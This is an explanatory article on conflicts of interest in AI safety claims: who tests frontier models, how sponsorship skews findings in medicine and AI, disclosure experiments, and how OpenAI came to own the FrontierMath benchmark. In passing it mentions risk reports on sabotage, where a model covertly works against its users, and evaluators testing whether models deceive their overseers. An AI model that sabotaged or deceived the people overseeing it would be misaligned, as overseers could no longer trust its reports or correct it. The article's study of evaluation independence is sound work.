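# Conflict-of-interest disclosure and correction of safety claims by AI developers

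## Safety claims and conflicts of interest

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish statements about the dangers of their systems, the tests those systems passed and the safeguards on them. These statements, and similar ones made on a developer's behalf, are safety claims. Governments, business customers and the public rely on them because few outsiders can check them. Testing often happens before a model's release, and the companies keep much of the relevant data private. Many of the outside experts who test a system or vouch for it have ties to its developer through fees, shares, past jobs or the need for access. Conflict-of-interest disclosure means telling readers about these ties. A correction is a public notice that fixes an error in a claim, and a retraction is one that withdraws a finding.

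### Who makes safety claims, and where

The most familiar document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. The level of detail varies considerably. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that system cards can give little detail on how testers reached their results, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found a similar lack of detail about the role outsiders played.

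A developer writes its safety framework earlier, setting out which abilities would count as dangerous and what it would do if it found them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, these frameworks usually work in two stages. Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as giving substantial help with chemical or biological weapons. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The resulting claim may be a single sentence, such as the Forum's example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". That claim depends on test results, assumptions and a chain of reasoning, any of which could be wrong. A risk report explains the reasoning at length. Anthropic wrote one on sabotage, the danger that a model might covertly work against the people who use it.

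Safety claims can also take shorter forms, such as benchmark results and expert statements. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and a score becomes a safety claim when a developer cites it as evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. An expert statement may be just a scientist's remark, in a launch announcement, that the company's precautions are adequate. It comes with no method to inspect, so readers can judge it only by the expert's standing.

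### Who does the testing

In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own system. In second-party evaluation, the developer hires a contractor to test it, and in third-party evaluation, an independent body tests it. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, places the three on a spectrum of independence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that readers judging the independence of an outside test need to know whether the developer pays the tester and whether it limits what the tester may disclose.

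Labels such as "third-party" are used more loosely than they are defined. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) applies the term to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, so an auditor from elsewhere in the same company would qualify. The Frontier Model Forum uses it even for outsiders who add capacity when the developer's own testers are stretched, which looks much like contract work. A reader who sees "third-party testing" in a system card therefore still has to find out who paid for the testing.

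Five evaluators come up repeatedly in this field:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments, including Anthropic's sabotage report.
- Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research group whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the body behind AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum conditions for independent evaluations.
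- Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI and runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests models before and after release.

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists checking companies' safety claims among the purposes of outside testing. It also says the science is too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model on their own initiative. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), such testing typically happens when a company opts in or when it commissions and pays for the work.

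### What a conflict of interest is

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher, defined it in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, as a set of conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest". The US Institute of Medicine, now part of the National Academies, adopted a close variant in its 2009 report on conflicts of interest. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* replaces "tends to be" with circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. The later wording is better because "tends to be" can sound like a finding about how someone actually reasoned.

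The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. For someone testing an AI system, it is an accurate finding about the system. A secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain or protect, such as money, promotion, recognition or the good of a friend. Most secondary interests are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary one in a professional decision. Deciding how much influence is "undue" requires judgement, as there is no numerical threshold. The committee's report cites research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing.

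A conflict of interest is a circumstance that exists whether or not anyone has been biased or done wrong. People accused of having one often reply that money would never change their findings. The National Academies committee answered that nobody can reliably establish motives from outside, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. A stronger reply is that others should judge their results, not their finances. That is sometimes good enough when other scientists can repeat the experiment. But most people who depend on a professional's decision cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The problem is particularly serious in AI, because readers of a system card cannot rerun a test on a model that the developer has not released.

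Once a conflict of interest has distorted a finding, it becomes a different offence, such as scientific misconduct or bribery, and calls for an investigation. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, therefore opposed rules against the "appearance" of a conflict, because such rules imply that no real conflict exists until somebody gives in to it.

The law professor Marc Rodwin accepts that a conflict of interest is not misconduct but thinks the medical definition is too broad. In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), he argued that in the legal tradition, a person has a conflict only when they have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also have incentives or loyalties that encourage them to breach it. He feared that without the requirement of an obligation, every possible source of bias would count as a conflict of interest.

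Conflicts of interest also vary in severity. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. How serious the harm could be depends on what is at stake, how far the consequences reach and whether anyone independent reviews the decision. Discretion matters especially in AI testing. A tester has little room for bias when marking multiple-choice answers against a key, but a lot when trying to elicit a dangerous ability from a model, because the result depends on how many prompts, tools and rounds of extra training the tester tries. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to elicit a model's full capabilities. A tester who wants a low score can therefore stop early without breaking any rule.

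### Money, other interests and institutions

Most conflict-of-interest rules focus on money. Thompson and the 2009 committee both defended this focus by arguing that financial gain is easier to count than ambition or friendship, and so easier to regulate fairly, even though it is no more corrupting.

Researchers disagree about whether conflict-of-interest rules should also cover non-financial interests. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) objected to treating interests in general as conflicts. They cited substantial evidence that commercial sponsorship biases research, and opened with *McTear v. Imperial Tobacco*, a 2005 Scottish case in which the judge considered the tobacco company's highly paid expert witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts for the smoker who had sued it. However, a 2025 review, *Understanding “interests”*,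 found less research on non-financial conflicts but growing evidence that they also cause problems, including conflicts that arise from career advancement and the wish to get along with others. For AI evaluation, it is sensible to distinguish opinions from benefits. A researcher who believes that AI is dangerous, or that it is safe, has a point of view, but one who needs something that a developer can grant or withhold is in a position much closer to that of a paid consultant.

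Interests can also belong to an organisation. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance on treatments, has distinguished payments to an individual from payments to a department or organisation that the individual manages. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of its guidelines programme, records that the institute also distinguished ties to the maker of the product under review from ties to the industry at large. By analogy, if an evaluator tests Anthropic's model, a consulting fee that Anthropic pays her is a personal interest, and a fee that it pays the laboratory she runs is an institutional one.

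Rodwin attributes institutional conflicts of interest to competing roles, such as evaluating a drug while earning income from its sale. The consulting firm Accenture is an example in AI. NPR reported that Anthropic had engaged Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with employee-like access, and that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies as part of their business relationship. An Accenture evaluator could own no Anthropic shares and still work for an organisation with a conflict.

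### Four responses and their limits

Thompson sorted the usual responses to conflicts of interest into disclosure, management and prohibition. Two forms of management are important enough to treat separately. Recusal keeps a person with a conflict out of the work or decision it affects, and divestment means giving up the financial interest.

Disclosure is the least burdensome response to a conflict of interest. Thompson says it should contain what the people affected would want to know to assess how severe the conflict is, so a bare mention of "a relationship with industry" is not enough. The 2009 committee gave the example of a researcher who reports a consulting payment as "over $20,000" when the true amount is $200,000. Even a full disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and readers may not know how far to discount a finding or have a better source to turn to. Thompson also warned that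 patients might become more trusting after a disclosure when they should be wary.

Recusal removes a conflicted person from a decision, but someone without the same interest must be able to take over. A hospital can often find another doctor, but a developer whose whole staff hold its shares has no employee without that interest, and the company cannot recuse itself from describing its own product. Partial recusal keeps the conflicted expert's knowledge available by letting them advise but not decide. Thompson thought, however, that any form of conflict management "turns into simply permitting" without sustained and independent oversight.

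Divestment works for interests that a person can sell or place in a blind trust, where a trustee manages them without telling the owner how. It does not address conflicts that come from a salary, a close friend on the developer's staff or the hope of a job there. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell when the evaluator needs to divest.

Prohibition, the strictest of the four, bars people with a given tie from the activity. A rule might, for example, keep a drug manufacturer's employees off the committee that writes guidelines for the drug's use. Prohibition still depends on disclosure to at least one authority, because nobody can enforce the rule without knowing about the tie. Its main drawback is the loss of expertise. The National Academies' *Patient Outcomes Research Teams (PORTS)* (1991) warned that senior researchers who faced such bans might decline federally supported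 research, or stop advising industry where their advice served the public. AI evaluation draws on a much smaller pool of experts. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that an employee of a developer holds shares in it worth three years of her salary. She has to decide whether a new model has crossed the company's threshold for help with cyberattacks, which the safety framework sets at twenty of forty test tasks. The model completes nineteen and comes so close on another that a scorer could mark it either way. If she counts it as completed, the launch will be delayed. She has a conflict of interest under both Thompson's definition and Rodwin's, even if she marks the task correctly. If she sold the shares, she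 would still have a salary, a bonus and colleagues who are waiting for the launch, and a colleague who took over the marking would probably own shares too. The useful remedies are to limit her discretion with a scoring rule that the company fixes before the test, and to have an outsider mark the doubtful task again. All first-party evaluation involves some version of this conflict, so it needs checking, but it is still worth using because the developer's staff know the system best.

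A small nonprofit that accepts no money from developers can still have a conflict of interest. Suppose its reputation and foundation grants depend on testing models before release, and for each model the developer chooses whether to invite it. If its staff find something embarrassing a week before a launch, they have to decide how bluntly to report it. A disclosure form that asked only about payments would not reveal this secondary interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and that researchers who probe them risk losing it. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Both definitions cover the nonprofit's case, since Rodwin counts rewards other than money as self-interest. *FLARE-AI*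 describes third-party evaluation as free of conflicts of interest, which may be true of a researcher who tests a public model without needing permission, but is not true of this nonprofit. The nonprofit cannot give up access and still do the test, so the remedy would have to come from outside, for instance through a law that stopped developers from choosing who tests their models.

The third case is a critic who works for a rival company and publishes an attack on a developer's safety claims. His employer gains if customers lose confidence in the developer. Whether he has a conflict of interest depends on the definition. For Rodwin, competing interests are a conflict of interest only if they compromise an obligation, and a man who argues openly as his company's representative doesn't owe readers an impartial verdict. Readers who know his employer can treat him as a partisan. If he leaves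 out his employer and signs as an independent expert, or agrees to act as an evaluator, he takes on a duty to report accurately and has a conflict of interest under either definition.

OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* counts as a positive development. Each company had a commercial reason to judge its competitor harshly, but also a reason to be lenient, because the competitor was writing a report on it at the same time. These conflicts of interest alone don't show whether the findings were biased, or in which direction.

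## What sponsorship does to findings and what disclosure changes

Readers can rarely tell from a single study whether the sponsor's money altered the result. Medical researchers therefore sort trials of drugs and devices by who paid for them and count how often each group favours the product. This method works because most trial reports declare their funding, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Psychologists and economists have also run experiments on how people respond when they learn about an adviser's or author's financial interests. AI evaluation is a younger field, with much less evidence on these questions.

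### How much sponsorship shifts results

The main reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues published in 2017 for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. *Epistemic Corruption* puts the number of trials covered by those papers at more than 8,000.

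Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (risk ratio, 95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independently funded studies of a product favoured it, these ratios would imply favourable results in about 64% of sponsored studies and favourable conclusions in 67%. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

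Safety claims about AI are more like findings about a drug's side effects than findings about whether it works. The Cochrane review included only four papers that compared results on harms, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could have been much less or much more favourable than others.

Sponsored studies may look better because companies pay to test products they already expect to succeed. The reviewers cannot rule this out, because they were comparing existing studies and could not assign sponsors at random. But better products would not explain why conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98), since a good drug gives authors no reason to draw conclusions that the results don't support. Only six papers measured this agreement, so the finding is suggestive.

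The reviewers found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers randomised patients, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, the practice of keeping people unaware of who is getting which treatment. Someone using the usual quality checklist would therefore have missed the skew. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool for assessing such studies counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

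The pattern varies across medicine. In surgery, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* listed 11 earlier studies. Five found an association with sponsorship and six did not, though only two of the 11 had searched for trials systematically. The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Both figures may be inflated, since successful trials probably attract more citations.

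### How honest researchers reach favourable findings

All of these differences can arise without anyone inventing data. Medical Xpress listed the possible causes the Cochrane reviewers had in mind, from the framing of the question to "spin" in the conclusions. The choices of comparison, outcome and what to publish are especially relevant to AI.

A company with a new painkiller can compare it with a dummy pill, a low dose of a rival drug or the rival at its best dose. All three trials may be properly randomised and blinded, but a doctor can use only the last to decide which drug to prescribe. AI testers make an equivalent choice when they decide how hard to push a model. Part of that choice is which tools, structured inputs and extra computing power to put around the model, which *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, calls "scaffolding". Suppose one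 team gives a model a single attempt at each of thirty hacking tasks, with no tools, and it completes four. Another team allows ten attempts and a program for running code, and it completes eleven. Both teams have reported honestly, but a developer that cites the first score as evidence of safety has done much the same as a drug company that chose a weak comparison.

Time matters for the same reason. A tester with two weeks may run out of time to find the prompts that work. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared the outside testing arrangements of eight developers, partly using the companies' own survey answers. The longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI.

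The choice of outcome is harder to spot. A heart drug's sponsor can measure cholesterol, which changes within months, as a stand-in for heart attacks, which matter to patients but take years to count. An early version of an AI model is also a stand-in if the developer keeps training it after the test. According to the Future of Life Institute, the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Google's outside testers worked on a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI gave its testers both early checkpoints of GPT-5 and the final launch candidates, which is better because they can check whether a finding holds after further training. Results from an early version can mislead in either direction, since later training may add safeguards or abilities.

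It also matters whether the safeguards were switched on during a test. Testing without them measures what the underlying model can do, while testing with them measures what a member of the public is likely to get from it. An accurate result of either kind can still mislead if the developer presents it as evidence of the other.

Finally, a sponsor can influence findings by choosing which results to publish. A sponsor that runs five trials and publishes only the two successful ones may report both accurately, but readers don't see the other three. Omissions can also occur within a single trial, as in the dispute over heart attacks missing from the published report of VIGOR, a trial of the painkiller Vioxx. AI developers run many tests while building a model and decide which ones to include in its system card. The Future of Life Institute recorded that OpenAI has the final say over what its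 system cards include from outside testers' reports, and that Google's own staff write up the outside findings. Readers of a system card usually have no list of planned tests to compare it with, so they cannot tell whether a missing test was left out or never run.

Drug companies almost always want results that favour their drug, but AI developers sometimes have reasons to overstate a danger. A researcher counting favourable findings in AI would therefore first have to define "favourable" for each claim.

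### The coin-jar experiment

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. The best-known evidence against relying on it comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which students were asked to guess the value of jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the procedure in detail.

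The researchers recruited 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned them to be advisers or estimators for six rounds, each with a different jar. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote down a guess.

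Estimators in all three groups earned more for being accurate, up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents. Advisers in the first group also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Advisers in the other two groups earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50. The researchers hid this conflict of interest from the estimators in one of these groups and disclosed it in the other, with a bold, underlined note directly beneath the adviser's suggestion. All advisers also wrote down a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what the advisers believed with what they advised.

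| Average per jar | Interests aligned | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure roughly doubled how much advisers exaggerated. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. Estimators who saw the disclosure seemed to discount the advice, but only by about $2.50 more than estimators who didn't, while the suggestions had risen by $4, so their errors grew. They also earned less and their advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical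 significance.

Cain and colleagues offered two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is that advisers strategically inflate a number when they expect the audience to discount it. The second, which they called moral licensing, is that people feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. Estimators, like other people, find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated figures such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling students that the source of the number had been trying to push them in one direction did not significantly change their answers.

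In the coin-jar experiment, students generally undervalued the jars, which held $18.16 on average, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the errors using the unconflicted advisers' private estimates in place of the true values, and disclosure still made estimators less accurate. They also ran a follow-up with 261 people using local house prices, which participants judged more accurately. Each adviser in the follow-up kept the same partner for four rounds and copied out the disclosure by hand. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when interests were aligned, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one.

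It is unclear how far these findings apply to professional evaluators. The students were anonymous and faced no penalty for bad advice, whereas an evaluator who signs a report may need readers' trust for years. Some later experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can offset the harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, replied that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain was defending his own earlier result, but the reply is a good one for AI testing, because a tester who gives up on a model slightly too early has not lied and may not realise that the client's interests affected the decision.

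### Doctors and peer reviewers

Professionals might handle disclosures better than students. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American internists three summaries each, describing trials of three invented drugs. They varied the quality of each trial, through features such as its size, blinding and dropout rate, and the funding statement, which named a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health, or was missing.

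The doctors could tell strong trials from weak ones, but at any given level of quality they found industry-funded trials less credible and were less willing to act on them. In a passage quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), the researchers worried about this because they thought a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. But *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a commentary on the study in The Incidental Economist, pointed out that readers cannot see withheld data, unpublished trials or ghostwriting, so it may be rational to trust a sponsored trial less than its visible quality suggests. The Cochrane reviewers could not explain the sponsorship gap with standard quality checks, which supports this view. Nobody knows, though, how much to discount a particular trial.

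The most instructive result for AI is that doctors gave more credence to trials with no funding statement than to trials that disclosed industry funding. If readers of system cards react the same way, evaluators who voluntarily disclose such funding will be trusted less than those who don't mention it.

The doctors also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, according to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012). That could have encouraged them to give the answer expected of a careful doctor. Other experiments found less evidence that disclosure changes doctors' judgements. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that a funding disclosure did not change how they rated the reliability or relevance of a study of a fictitious antipsychotic, despite their stated attitudes to the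 industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a similar trial among general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, avoided the problem of invented studies by using real manuscripts. Their trial ran at the Annals of Emergency Medicine from 2014 to 2018, with 838 peer reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Some reviewers of each paper received the authors' full conflict-of-interest declarations within a day of getting the manuscript, and others did not. The editors did not know about the trial while it was running.

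Reviewers who received the declarations rated the papers' overall quality at 2.74 on average on a five-point scale, and those who did not rated it at 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the informed reviewers gave an average of 2.96 and the others 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant. The journal's editors had said in earlier research that it would take a gap of about 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper, and the trial was large enough to detect a gap of that size. Most of the informed reviewers remembered seeing the declarations. In a follow-up survey, reviewers said that conflicts of interest mattered and that they could correct for them when they were disclosed.

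Loewenstein, who also worked on the coin-jar experiment, told Carnegie Mellon University that the trial was further evidence that disclosure had not dealt with conflicts of interest in medicine. That claim goes further than the data, because leaving the scores unchanged was a mistake only if the conflicts had made the papers worse, which the trial did not test. Many of the declared ties were to governments, universities or nonprofits, and only 115 manuscripts reported commercial funding. John and colleagues suggested a simpler reason for the result, which was that nobody had told the reviewers what to do with the information. A reviewer who learns that a drug company paid an author might recommend rejection, check the statistics more closely or ask for another expert, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among these responses.

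### What researchers have measured in AI

The AI research closest to the medical work compares what developers report with what outsiders report. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of which came entirely from third parties. They scored each on whether and how it covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data and moderation staff.

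Developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and declining on bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously, but they could not fill every gap because only a developer can authoritatively report where its data came from or what its infrastructure cost. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or met a legal requirement. Commercial interests thus seem to affect which subjects companies report on.

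Reuel and colleagues designed their study to measure coverage, not to find out whether those interests also change the results. A developer that skips a test has not necessarily hidden a bad score. The two groups of sources also differed in ways that could favour the outsiders. The researchers accepted developers' blog posts and press releases, but they searched for third-party work mainly in peer-reviewed papers and on leaderboards, which rank models by score. They also left out the reports that matter most for claims about catastrophic risk, those by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, because these concerned subjects outside the study's scope, such as biological weapons.

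The paper discloses that some coauthors had contributed to models or evaluations in the study, and states that everyone's work went through the same procedure. It does not specify which coauthors or which models. Readers therefore know that a conflict exists but cannot judge how serious it is.

A direct test of sponsorship would have two teams examine the same version of a model for the same dangerous ability, one paid by the developer and the other by an independent fund. A lottery would decide who paid which team, much as researchers randomised payment arrangements in an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Both teams would need equal access and time, because differences in either could be mistaken for an effect of funding. Each would record its planned tests in advance. Raters who did not know who had funded each report would then judge how dangerous it made the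 model look, and a third team with far more time would try to establish what the model could actually do.

Such a study would have one advantage over studies in medicine, because two teams can test identical copies of a model, which is impossible with patients. But gathering enough evaluations would be difficult. If independent testers reached favourable findings half the time, detecting a gap as large as the one in the Cochrane review would take around 200 evaluations in each group, and more if many of them covered the same few models.

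Selective reporting would be easier to measure. An embedded evaluator could log every safety test a developer ran on a model, then compare the log with the system card. Researchers could study disclosure using real decisions, as John and colleagues did. They might show corporate buyers or government officials a system card with or without a statement of who paid the testers, and record whether those readers approved the model for use.

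### Whether disclosure is enough

The argument for relying on disclosure is that readers can allow for a conflict of interest themselves, and the field keeps its scarce experts. The experiments give little support to the claim about readers. Only some doctors made allowances. Disclosure did not change the scores given by peer reviewers, who were experts and had the whole manuscript. Most readers of a system card are in a weaker position, closer to that of the estimators who saw the jar for ten seconds.

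The opposing argument, that disclosure licenses bias, has clear experimental support, but only from people playing a game for small sums. Estimators in the coin-jar study earned the most when their advisers had no conflict, so the better lesson is to remove conflicts where possible, not to keep evaluators' funding private. Secrecy would also make bias harder to study, since the Cochrane reviewers could compare sponsored trials with others only because the sponsors were known.

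Disclosure may do more to change the behaviour of the people who must disclose. John and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid a conflicted relationship, or tone down their recommendations, if they know they will have to declare the relationship. American laws on disclosing payments to doctors have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises studies which found that a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several classes of drug, both branded and generic. The studies also found that a federal law barely changed average payments from drug companies and led them to pay more money to fewer doctors.

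Disclosure is worth requiring, but a statement of who paid for a test is not much use by itself. Kesselheim and colleagues reached a similar view about medicine and called for open protocols, open data and independent review of trial outcomes. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be to report which version was tested, what time and tools the testers had, and every test they planned, alongside the source of their funding. Readers could then look for specific choices through which a developer's money might have affected the result.

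## Who pays for a test, owns its data and approves its publication

A funding disclosure covers only one of the ways a developer can shape an outside evaluation. The company may also own the test, see the questions in advance, decide what the evaluator can examine, or have the right to cut the evaluator's text. An evaluator can be free of one of these controls and subject to another. METR takes no fee for assessing Anthropic, yet Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from a report METR published in November 2026. Epoch AI took OpenAI's money to build FrontierMath but kept the right to publish any company's scores on it. Each kind of control therefore needs its own disclosure.

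### How a sponsor can shape a finding

An evaluator paid by a client has a reason to keep that client happy, especially if it might win another contract. Readers need to know the amount, its share of the evaluator's income, any conditions on payment and any payment in kind. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage). METR also uses these for research and engineering, so they benefit it beyond the evaluations themselves. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could probably buy tokens if a developer stopped giving them away, but not access to unreleased models.

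The owner of a test decides who else can use or inspect it. A developer that owns a benchmark could refuse to let other researchers see the questions, and errors that favour its own model might then go unnoticed. The disclosure should name the owner of the questions, answers and results, and list what the evaluator can do without the owner's permission.

A developer that sees the questions and answers early can train its model on them, which makes the score nearly useless. Even without such training, it can inflate the score, for example by trying twenty versions of a model on the same problems and releasing the one that does best. Part of that version's lead is luck, so its score will overstate how well it does on new problems. Readers need to know who had which questions and answers, from what date, and what they promised not to do with them.

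What an evaluator can find depends on its access. A team may honestly report that it saw no sign of a problem when the evidence was in a log it could not open. The remedy is for the report to list what the evaluator asked for and did not get, and who chose the model version, the documents and the staff to be interviewed.

A developer's control over the text can range from a chance to correct factual errors to a veto over the whole report. Redaction, the removal of information at the developer's demand, falls between the two. Redacted reports are hard to judge because a conclusion can remain after the developer has removed the evidence for it. Readers need to know who could demand cuts, on what grounds, which conclusions rest on the missing material, and whether the developer saw a draft. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it disclosed that both the report and the review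 had gone through several revisions as METR questioned the company's drafts and obtained more evidence. Those revisions may well have improved both documents, but they were also an opportunity for influence.

Current advice on writing up evaluations concentrates on method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe the claim under test, the system, the time and computing budget, and their checks for distorted scores. These include a check for contamination, which occurs when a model has already been exposed to the test material. The playbook doesn't recommend reporting who paid for the test, who owned it or who approved the text, even though a sponsor's ownership of a test is an obvious route to contamination.

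### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

These facts came out one at a time for the FrontierMath benchmark. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 advanced problems that form the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

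The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch AI could still tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but it did not do so systematically, and it did not name the company to those it told. Contributors worked under confidentiality rules meant to stop the problems from leaking, so many had good reason to assume that no AI developer would see their work. The omission mattered because a developer can use hard problems with worked solutions to improve its models as well as measure them, and some mathematicians might have refused to help improve them.

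Epoch AI asked for permission to name OpenAI before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but had not received it by then, and the first version of the paper did not mention OpenAI. Readers had no reason to think any developer had backed the test.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Shortly before, OpenAI had given Epoch AI permission to disclose their partnership. Epoch AI announced the partnership and added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions. "Support" could have meant a small grant, free use of a model or some advice. OpenAI had also run the test itself, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said afterwards that his organisation had not yet verified the score.

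Contributors and other researchers then began asking questions in public. A member of Epoch AI's staff replied in an online discussion that the organisation had made a mistake by not insisting on being open with the mathematicians. He said the contract had barred it from revealing who the funder was or that the funder had access to the data. In its formal statement, Epoch AI acknowledged that its communication with contributors "should have been more systematic and transparent". The two accounts are compatible if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but allowed it to mention an AI company in general terms. If so, OpenAI was responsible for the secrecy towards the public, and Epoch AI for much of the secrecy towards its contributors.

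Epoch AI promised to change its practice so that all contributors could learn about industry funding and data access before they took part. It also promised to publish this information without waiting for questions. The promise soon applied to new work, because OpenAI had already commissioned further, harder problems.

### The hold-out set and the promise not to train

Epoch AI's technical remedy was a hold-out set, meaning problems kept back so that a developer cannot prepare for them. When Epoch AI published its clarification, it was finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. If a model did much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, OpenAI's early access to the solutions would be a likely explanation.

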